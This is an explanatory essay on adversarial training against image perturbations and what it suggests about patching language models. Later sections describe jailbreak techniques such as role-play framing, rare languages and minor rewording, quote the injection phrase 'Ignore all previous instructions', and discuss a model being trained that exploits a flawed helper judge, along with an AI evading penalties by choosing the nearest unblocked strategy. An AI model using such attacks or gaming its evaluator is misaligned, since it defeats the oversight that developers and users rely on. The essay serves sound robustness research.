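# Norm-bounded image perturbations as a best case for iterative patching

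## Small image perturbations and training against them

A norm-bounded perturbation is a change to a computer program's input whose size, measured by a mathematical norm, stays below a fixed limit. In image recognition, such a change can be too faint for a person to notice and still make the program misread the picture. Researchers have trained programs to withstand these changes for more than a decade, and the best one on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, still fails on about a quarter of the test images. These results interest people outside image recognition because developers repair language models, the programs behind chatbots, in a similar way, by finding a failure, training the model against it and then looking for the next one. Whether the image results are a fair guide to that process is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on the details of the image work.

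### Classifiers and the images that fool them

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, a training program feeds the network a picture with a known label and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions, the network labels most new pictures correctly.

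This work often uses two sets of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is far larger, with more than 1.2 million images of 256 by 256 pixels in 1,000 categories, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). It was the basis of the yearly recognition contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Most of the evidence on small perturbations comes from CIFAR-10, which *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) calls the most commonly studied dataset for adversarial robustness.

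The problem dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's error. They reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures, so the fault was not an accident of one training run. The stock illustration, reprinted in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after a change no viewer would spot. An adversarial example is an input like this one, which somebody has changed on purpose, within an allowed limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Theorists were still studying the phenomenon in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*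 (2026).

### How large the set of allowed changes is

"Small" needs a definition before anybody can train against it. The usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm (read "ell-infinity"), which is the largest change made to any single value in the image. If δ stands for the whole list of changes, one for each value, and ε for the limit, the perturbation set is

$$S = \{\delta : \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

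Mathematicians call this set a ball, but in the ℓ∞ case it is a cube, because every value can change by at most ε and all of them can change at once. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 8/255.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale that range to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move up or down by at most eight steps. Each value therefore has 17 options, including staying the same, and one image has about 17^3072 allowed versions, or roughly 10^3780. The exact count is a little lower because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, an altered image must stay within the 0 to 255 range, so a value that starts at 0 can only go up and has nine options. A machine that had checked a billion billion versions every second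 since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36 of them.

You can check whether an image belongs to the set by subtracting the original and looking at the largest difference. But the set has too many members to go through one by one, so a defender who knows exactly what it contains still has to search it.

### Searching with gradients

The search is easy because an attacker who has the network can compute how the loss changes with each pixel value, using the same arithmetic that shows how it changes with each weight. The attacker can then use this gradient to change the pixels in ways that raise the loss and push the network towards a wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the shortest version, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With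 this single step, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps instead of one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. One step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

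Here x is the original image, x^t the altered image after t steps, y the correct label and θ the network's weights. L is the loss, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixel values. sgn keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and α is the step size. If a step takes any pixel value beyond the limit, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

Under the CIFAR-10 limit, a pixel value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, for example 125, and moves the value by a fixed step, here 2. If the gradient is positive, the value goes to 127. If it is positive again, the step takes the value to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. The attack updates the other 3,071 values in the same way at the same time.

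This procedure is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the set, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that mattered by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist where gradient-based methods would not find them.

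### Adversarial training as a loop

The goal of the defence fits in one line, which Mądry and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on one image x with label y using any allowed change δ. The symbol 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over images and labels drawn from the data source D. The minimum on the left is the defender's problem of choosing the weights θ that make this average as low as possible. If the value fell nearly to zero, no allowed change would fool the network, whatever method the attacker used.

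Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so in practice PGD stands in for it and training becomes a loop:

1. Take a batch of training images and attack each one with PGD, using the network's current weights.
2. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with the original labels as the right answers.
3. Take the next batch and attack the network again, now with its new weights.

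This procedure is called adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of length 2 within a limit of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), and started the attack from a new random point each time they reused an image. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, gives some reason to expect the loop to work. Under certain smoothness conditions, the gradient at the worst allowed image gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not strictly meet these conditions, but the worst-case loss on the training images still fell steadily. The TRADES loss, a popular variant, combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a penalty for how much the attack changes the network's output, and a weight β sets the balance between the two.

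This is an unusually thorough form of patching. If a defender collects fooling images only once and trains on those, the network can learn to handle them and remain just as vulnerable to others. Mądry and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained networks at the full limit on images from the one-step method. The networks overfitted to the narrow range of images that method produces, and PGD still defeated them.

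The PGD loop leaves much less room for this, because the attack always targets the network as it stands after the latest repair. If fixing one weakness opens another, the next round of attacks can target the new one. The loop also runs a very large number of attacks. One of the schedules that Debenedetti and colleagues used makes 100 passes over the training data, which means five million attacks for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best classifier on 300 million computer-generated images with ten PGD steps per attack, so each training step took nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A team of human testers probably couldn't report a chatbot's failures at anything like that rate.

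### Why measured robustness is an upper estimate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every allowed change, so an image counts as an error if the classifier mislabels even one of the 10^3780 allowed variants. An ordinary network on RobustBench, trained without attacks, has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

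Robust accuracy is defined exactly, but no efficient method is known for computing it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, points out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore attack each test image and count those the model still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have been too weak. Because the count includes every image whose attack failed, published robust accuracy is an upper estimate. Certified methods, which prove that no allowed change can alter the label, give a lower estimate, but it is often well below the true value.

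*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested 49 published classifiers and found that the original papers had overestimated robust accuracy for all but one. The overestimate was more than ten percentage points for thirteen classifiers, including eight for which it was more than thirty.

One common cause is rounding. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. When that probability is very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and the network looks robust. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to create this effect, and it doesn't change the network's decisions. One classifier in the re-test had 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the standard loss and 0.00% under PGD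 with a different loss.

AutoAttack, the tool that Croce and Hein built for the re-test, guards against such accidents by combining four attacks that the user does not have to tune. Two are forms of PGD that automatically shorten their steps when progress stalls. One uses the standard loss, and the other uses a loss that is based on ratios between the network's scores and does not flatten when the network is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image. An image counts as a failure for the network if any of the four attacks succeeds.

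RobustBench ranks classifiers by this test, with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and assumes the attacker knows the network completely. It excludes designs that tend to obstruct the attacks without making the classifier more robust, such as networks that behave randomly. It also invites outsiders to try stronger attacks and records the results. One leading CIFAR-10 entry scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10% and moved it to second place. Another entry's score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

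Both of the entries corrected above added an unusual component to an adversarially trained network. Two other entries, which used adversarial training without such a component, lost 0.02 points or less under an extra attack. For plain adversarial training, the upper estimate is probably close to the true value, though nobody can prove how close.

### Patching a language model

Iterative patching of a language model means finding a failure, training the model against it, and repeating in the hope of eliminating all failures. Suppose testers discover that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison but complies when the request is framed as a scene in a play. The developer trains the model further on a few thousand such requests paired with refusals, and the trick stops working. Then a user finds that the same request succeeds in a rarely spoken language, and the developer repeats the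 process. Some failures involve no trickery, as when a model flatters its user or invents a reference. These failures are open-ended, meaning that nobody can list or define in advance all the forms the misbehaviour may take or all the inputs that may trigger it.

Compared with this routine, the image problem looks like a best case for patching, partly because it is exactly specified. A change is allowed if it satisfies one inequality, and the classifier has failed if its answer differs from the known label. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful, although the rule assumes that the label still fits the altered image.

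Searching for failures also takes little compute. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a program can generate new failures in bulk throughout training without a person having to devise them.

The defender also knows the norm and the limit before training begins, and the test uses the same ones. Croce and colleagues list this match among the features of their benchmark. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, trains on failures that people have already reported, and the next user can try something else.

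## What adversarial training has achieved since 2017

Adversarial training has made classifiers much harder to fool, but progress has slowed, and an attacker can still fool the best network on many images. On CIFAR-10, with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Bartoldson and colleagues set the current record of 73.71% in 2024. Ordinary classifiers reach up to 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones.

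### The record on CIFAR-10

The table shows how the record has changed, using selected entries from the RobustBench list of April 2026. The list relies on AutoAttack, which was still the standard test in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training on PGD attacks | 44.04% | 87.14% |
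| 2019 | TRADES loss | 53.08% | 84.92% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | Larger network, with extra images | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% | 93.25% |
| 2023 | Modified network design | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images, deeper network | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Nearly three quarters of the total gain came in the first three years. By October 2020, the top entry on RobustBench stood at 65.87%, and the next four years added fewer than eight points. The 71.07% in the table is from Peng and colleagues' 2023 network, which held the record before Bartoldson's.

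Bunzel names a different leader, MeanSparse, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. MeanSparse is a component that researchers add to a network after training, to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The 75.28% is its score under AutoAttack alone, and it is the entry that fell to 73.10% under a further attack. That attack leaves the component in place when it runs the network, but swaps in a smoother function when it computes the gradient. The correction matters because this MeanSparse entry is built on Bartoldson's own network, which scores 73.71% without it. The same thing happened to a second MeanSparse entry, built on the network of Peng and colleagues, which scored 72.08% under AutoAttack and 68.94% after the correction. In both cases the apparent gain was an error of measurement. (Two captions in Bunzel's paper also give 64% as the ceiling on CIFAR-10, one for clean accuracy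 and one for robust accuracy. Both contradict the paper's own text and the leaderboard.)

The 2024 record still seems to stand. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) ranks Bartoldson's network first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Two years without a new record are only weak evidence of a barrier, though, because several recent papers were not attempts to set one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a change to a network's internal signals that raised a small network's accuracy under a group of attacks by 4.99 points. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) presents a way to clean an image before classifying it and claims results generally comparable to those of the best methods that use no extra data.

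### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Scores are lower when a classifier chooses among more classes. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but are divided into 100 classes. At the same limit of 8/255, the leading network on RobustBench has 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 96.08% on unaltered images.

For ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, Bunzel gives a top robust accuracy of 62.12%. Accuracy on unaltered images is 78.80%, compared with 91.0% for the best ordinary model. The smaller limit makes the robust score hard to compare with the other two. The score may also be too high, because it is another AutoAttack score for a MeanSparse network. On the two CIFAR datasets, the adapted attack lowered every MeanSparse entry by between two and a little over three points.

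Ordinary progress in image recognition has by itself done little to solve the problem. In tests for *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%.

### Where the gains came from

Extra training images produced one of the largest gains. Two RobustBench entries from October 2020 come from the same paper and use the same type of network, but only one used additional training images from outside CIFAR-10. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87% and clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%.

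Researchers later turned to synthetic images, which a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce in almost any quantity. For their record, Bartoldson and colleagues mixed one real image with every seven synthetic ones. A network they trained on synthetic images alone reached 71.7%, still above every earlier record.

Larger networks also helped. One team trained three networks of increasing size with 100 million synthetic images each, and robust accuracy rose from 58.50% to 63.38% to 66.10%. But network size has to be in proportion to the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing budget as an earlier record holder to train a network less than a third as large on more images, and its robust accuracy was about a point higher (71.59% against 70.69%). They project that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however far anyone scales this method.

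The contribution of changes to the loss is harder to measure. The TRADES entry scores nine points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues with the same type of network, but the two may also differ in when training stopped. Timing matters because of robust overfitting, in which a network gets worse at resisting attacks on new images as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small network whose robust accuracy on test images jumped after 100 passes over the training data, when the training program first reduced the size of its weight updates, and then declined. A researcher who keeps the weights from the peak gets a better score without a new method. More recent changes to the loss have brought little improvement. Two entries on RobustBench use the same type of network and 20 million synthetic images each, and the one with the newer loss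 scores 0.42 points higher.

So most of the measurable progress came from running the same loop with more images and bigger networks.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it worse at labelling ordinary pictures. In Bunzel's survey, the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that use the 8/255 limit average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best ordinary model. The average gap is nearly 18 points on ImageNet and more than 29 on CIFAR-100.

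Those figures overstate the effect of adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary models have different designs and some were trained on huge outside photo collections. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary networks of the same design. Where published results allowed an exact match, the average gap was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 average is the least certain of the three, because only 10 of the 38 models had an exact match.

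The averages also include many old models, and newer robust models lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Bartoldson's network has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, about one point below the ordinary network on RobustBench. This comparison slightly favors Bartoldson's network, because an ordinary network might also have improved with 300 million synthetic images.

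It is still an open question whether the remaining loss of clean accuracy can be avoided. Bunzel cites a 2019 theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that found the trade-off to be inherent. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) suggests that at least part of the loss is avoidable. The researchers picked out the training images that a network labelled correctly but that an attack of one tenth the usual strength could make it mislabel. When they weakened the training attacks on those images, the network's robustness barely changed, and with a suitable strength its clean accuracy improved. Weakening the attacks on the other images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to gain almost no robustness from attacking borderline images at full strength.

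### Defences that failed under adapted attacks

Adversarial training dominates the record partly because so many rival defences failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and broke all of them. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas and did not drop any after seeing the results. Nearly all the original papers had already included tests with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence.

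Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code, worked out which part of the defence was stopping the attack, and aimed a simpler attack at that part. In most cases, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. They sent their findings to the defences' inventors, who all acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one group that did not reply.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, is a defence that can look strong because it makes fooling images harder to find with gradients, even though they still exist. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which signals are kept, so the network's output changes abruptly and the gradient is no longer a useful guide for an attacker. An attacker can still search for fooling images without a gradient. The version on RobustBench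 has a clean accuracy of 79.28% and scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. A further test, which included 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack, lowered that to 7.40%.

Several inventors of new defences had combined them with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either part alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were weaker than adversarial training by itself. If the attack used in training cannot get past the added defence, training never includes the images that would fool the network.

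They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. The maintainers of RobustBench agree that such testing is hard to standardise, but argue that a fixed test is accurate enough if the leaderboard restricts which designs it accepts. Either way, the failures matter for the comparison with language models. Adversarial training is what survived when others tried hard to break the alternatives, so the images that remain vulnerable are not the result of researchers settling on a poor method.

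### What certified methods prove

Certified methods offer a stronger guarantee than any test, because a proof that succeeds for an image also rules out attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Randomized smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. The program adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If a large majority of copies get the same label, a small change to the original cannot overturn the vote. In its simplest form, the guarantee covers every change up to a length of

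$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label (which must be above one half), and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The program estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, at a level the user chooses in advance.

R measures length in the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the method is a poor fit for the usual CIFAR-10 limit. If all 3,072 values change by 8/255, the total length is 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. To cover that distance with σ = 0.5, the network would have to give the winning label to about 99.975% of the noisy copies. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 0.5 would obscure most of the picture.

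Other methods calculate how far the network's output scores can move when the image varies anywhere within the limit. The correct label is safe if its lowest possible score is still above the highest possible score of every other label. One network on RobustBench provably resists every change within the full 8/255 limit on 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between these two numbers. The trade-off is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. That network dates from 2020, and newer ones may do better.

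More recent certified work often uses easier limits. *LipShiFT* (2025), which presents a certifiably robust image network, reports results for an ℓ2 limit of 36/255. The largest change allowed under the usual CIFAR-10 limit is about twelve times as long in the ℓ2 norm. Even at the easier limit, LipShiFT does not yet match the leading certified network on any of the three datasets tested.

### The gap in images per hundred

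The next table uses the scores above to separate the images that a network gets wrong without an attack from those it gets wrong only when attacked. Rounding makes the CIFAR-100 row add up to 101.

| Classifier | Wrong without an attack | Right until attacked | Right under every attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 13 | 43 | 44 |
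| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 20 | 74 |
| Leading network, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 33 | 43 |
| MeanSparse, ImageNet | 21 | 17 | 62 |

On CIFAR-10, the best network misclassifies about 26 of every 100 images under attack. It would get six of those wrong anyway, and it labels the other 20 correctly until somebody alters them within a limit that its developers knew before training began. For the 2017 network, that second group was 43 images, so seven years of work cut the number by a little more than half. People also misread some of the 20 altered images, so the real shortfall is smaller than the score indicates.

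## The argument that patching language models will fare worse

The best-case argument is that iterative patching should work less well on language models than it has on image perturbations. Some images remain vulnerable after years of adversarial training, even though the failures in that setting are fully specified. Language models are harder to patch because their failures are open-ended.

Researchers have linked adversarial robustness and AI alignment since at least 2017, when Ian Goodfellow, one of the inventors of the fast gradient sign method, gave a talk called *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* at an AI alignment workshop. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the argument. It argues that security problems in language models are less clearly defined than the image problem, harder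 to solve and harder to evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. A longer version, *Position* (2025), is subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Two of the 2025 paper's four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had earlier led the study that broke thirteen image defences.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

A program can instantly check whether an image classifier has failed, but Rando and colleagues point out that no such check exists for a chatbot's free-form answers. Developers want helpful, honest and harmless replies, while attackers want harmful ones, and all of these terms need interpretation. Even people can struggle to judge a reply, since a non-expert may not know whether bomb-making instructions would work.

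Carlini raised the same difficulty in a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He asked what mathematical function equals 1 when a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise. Even that function would be little help in searching for an attack, because it gives 0 to both an attempt that nearly worked and a hopeless one. Researchers therefore use a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". As Carlini noted, a model that passes this test may still answer a differently worded request.

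The inputs are just as loosely defined. Researchers almost always let the attacker type anything, and then have to decide which successes count. A user who pastes in a harmful paragraph and asks the model to repeat it may get harmful text, but has exposed no real weakness. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. This is a serious attack on a language model, because the attacker may get dangerous information even if the model's other abilities suffer. It would be pointless with an image classifier, since anyone can train one to give wrong answers.

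*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) differs on one part of this argument. It calls attacks on chatbots a "substantially more clear-cut" setting than attacks on text classifiers. An attacker who rewords a document to fool a classifier has to show that the new wording hasn't changed the document's true category. Attacks on chatbots don't need this check, because in theory no wording of a request should produce harmful content. The two views are compatible, because any input is allowed in the chatbot setting, but the rule for outputs still depends on what counts as harmful.

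### Finding the failures

Adversarial training works only as well as its search for adversarial examples. Carlini reminded his audience that the gradient makes this search automatic for images. The search is harder for text because text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pixel value can move from 120 to 122, but no token is a small step away from "cat", so a program has to try whole substitutions and can use the gradient only as a rough guide.

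Rando and colleagues say that this makes good attacks hard to find, even when the attacker only wants a reply that begins with "Sure". Automated searches typically produce gibberish, while people succeed by giving the model a persona, spreading a request over several messages or using a con artist's tricks. As evidence that people still do better, they cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues of human attacks spread over several messages.

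Zou and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. Their automated attack had failed to get GPT-3.5 to comply with some harmful requests, so one of the researchers reworded those requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked, often after a change as small as replacing "Generate instructions" with "Create a tutorial". Both results concern older models and older search programs, so the human advantage may be smaller now.

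A weak search for attacks undermines the repair as well as the test. A language model trained on the attacks that a program can find today might end up like the image classifiers trained on the one-step attack, and its developer would have no equivalent of PGD to reveal the problem. According to Rando and colleagues, developers mostly train language models against attacks already known to succeed. This is true even of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Success there is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the model sent a forbidden message. But most of the attacks are handwritten lines such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and they depend so much on context that nobody can generate them in bulk the way PGD generates images.

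### Checking whether a repair worked

Mistakes in testing are common even with images. In his talk, Carlini demonstrated one in the testing of a defence that a leading security conference had published that year. The network was 92% accurate on ordinary images, and the inventors' own attack raised its accuracy instead of lowering it. Carlini changed one character in their code, so that the attack followed the gradient in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

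He said that he could tell within two days whether an image defence works, and that he doubted anyone could do this for a language model. One reason is the shortage of strong attacks. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) built test cases where a brute-force search had shown that some input would make the model fail. The best automated attacks of the time could not find it. The same attacks had succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an open chatbot. Later that year, a new attack by Zou and colleagues got harmful behaviour from Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests. The two tests targeted different kinds of output, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the earlier success rate was probably low more because the attacks were weak than because Vicuna was robust.

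Scoring the answers introduces further errors. Researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Rando and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. Many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the content is harmless. An attack that works on the model may also cause the judge to misclassify the reply. If a developer builds the same judge into the defence and blocks every reply it labels harmful, the defence automatically gets a perfect score. A model that refuses everything would also look perfectly safe, so a fair test has to measure usefulness too, across tasks as varied as the model's possible failures. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so outsiders often can't repeat a test on the same system.

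### Why the failures may not run out

Stanislav Fort, who researches image robustness, applies the image results directly to patching in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*. He notes that failures can be both extremely rare and extremely numerous. If only one in 10^100 of the allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 image fooled a network, random testing would never find one, yet about 10^3680 would exist, and an attacker could use a gradient to find one directly. Fort describes adversarial training as patching this space by hand and doubts that any method based on listing bad behaviours can keep up. In his view, the failure to fix the problem in vision, which is "likely much easier to solve", does not bode well for alignment.

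Describing adversarial training as removing errors one by one is a little unfair. The best networks trained this way resist attacks on most test images, which they never trained on, so what they learned from one set of failures carried over to others, though not to all.

Fort later returned to the comparison in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). He and his colleagues measured how much of the space of possible images a network confidently assigns to a single class, and found it vastly larger than the part people would assign to that class. They call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem" for alignment, which they suggest may be even harder. Both tasks require good behaviour over an exponentially large space of inputs.

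Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, used a different argument to raise a similar worry in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He considers an AI that searches for the best way to achieve a goal. If its developers add a penalty meant to rule out the action it chooses and everything like it, the next-best action may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. For example, an AI built to make people happy might decide to give them heroin. If its developers forbid that, it is likely to find another drug or trick with much the same effect.

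Yudkowsky expects this only when the AI is searching for ways to meet a goal, the options are too varied for anyone to list all the near neighbours of a forbidden one, and the AI lacks an exact test of what people value. A developer can finish patching in noughts and crosses, where they can examine every square, and in chess, where the rules define exactly which final positions are wins.

Image perturbations don't fit neatly into either category. They have an exact rule, as chess does, yet classifiers still need repairs. This is probably because a chess program can apply its rule to any final position, whereas a classifier has the correct labels only for its training images and must infer the rest.

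Another difference is that the AI itself does the searching in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, while an outside attacker does it in the image work. But when developers use one model to help train another, the model being trained can take the attacker's place. If the helper scores the main model's answers, training rewards the main model for any answer that the helper wrongly approves, so the main model can end up exploiting the helper's weaknesses. FAR AI rated this risk for a range of popular alignment methods in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The group acknowledges that its ratings are subjective, but it rated none of the methods as free of risk.

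### The argument as premises

Set out in steps, the best-case argument runs as follows.

1. Norm-bounded perturbations are fully specified, and a program can find and check the failures automatically.
2. About a decade of adversarial training has still left a large share of test images vulnerable to them.
3. The failures of language models are open-ended, and people have more trouble defining, finding and checking them.
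4. A problem gets no easier to patch as its failures become less well specified.
5. Iterative patching will therefore leave language models at least as vulnerable.

Good evidence supports the first three premises. The fourth usually goes unstated, although Rando and colleagues come close to stating it when they write that, without progress on carefully defined problems, "we have little hope of addressing the broader, fuzzier challenges of language model security".

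In one situation the fourth premise is simply true. Keep the model and the definition of failure fixed, and let the attacker's options grow from a set S to a larger set T that contains it. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in T} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

because every change that was available before is still available. Carlini had this kind of case in mind when he urged alignment researchers not to choose a problem that is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". Chatbots that accept pictures come close to being one, since an attacker can alter the pixels. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this to several open-source chatbots and got them to produce text that their training was meant to prevent.

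The inequality doesn't apply to a chatbot that reads only text, because its inputs contain no pixels and its outputs are not labels. As a general rule, the fourth premise is false. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make a cat, yet ordinary networks label nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. An exact definition doesn't guarantee a solution either. Cryptographers and image researchers both had exactly defined problems, but only the cryptographers solved theirs. In a set of slides, Carlini (2022) contrasts image defences with symmetric-key cryptography, which had the AES cipher within six years. He considers AES "basically perfect".

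So something other than poor specification must make the image problem hard, and the argument holds only if the same thing affects language models. It probably does if the cause is the number of inputs, as Salvatore and colleagues believe. But if the cause is specific to pixels, the record of patching image models is little evidence about language models.

Carlini himself has reservations about this argument. When somebody asked after his talk whether text might be easier to defend than images, he agreed that it might be "a lot easier", because text gives the attacker fewer dimensions to work with. He compared an image of a million values with a prompt of perhaps a thousand words, each chosen from about 100,000 tokens. (The advantage depends on the image. A thousand such tokens can form 10^5000 prompts, more than the 10^3780 allowed versions of a CIFAR-10 image.) He was more concerned that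 he would have no way of knowing if somebody solved the problem for text.

### How much follows

"Fare worse" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that patching will never eliminate all failures. A stronger claim is that patching cannot give worst-case assurance, meaning good grounds to believe that no input will produce a particular behaviour, such as giving bomb-making instructions. Showing that some failures will remain does not establish this stronger claim, because a developer might achieve that assurance for one behaviour while thousands of lesser failures remained. The strongest claim is that patching is useless.

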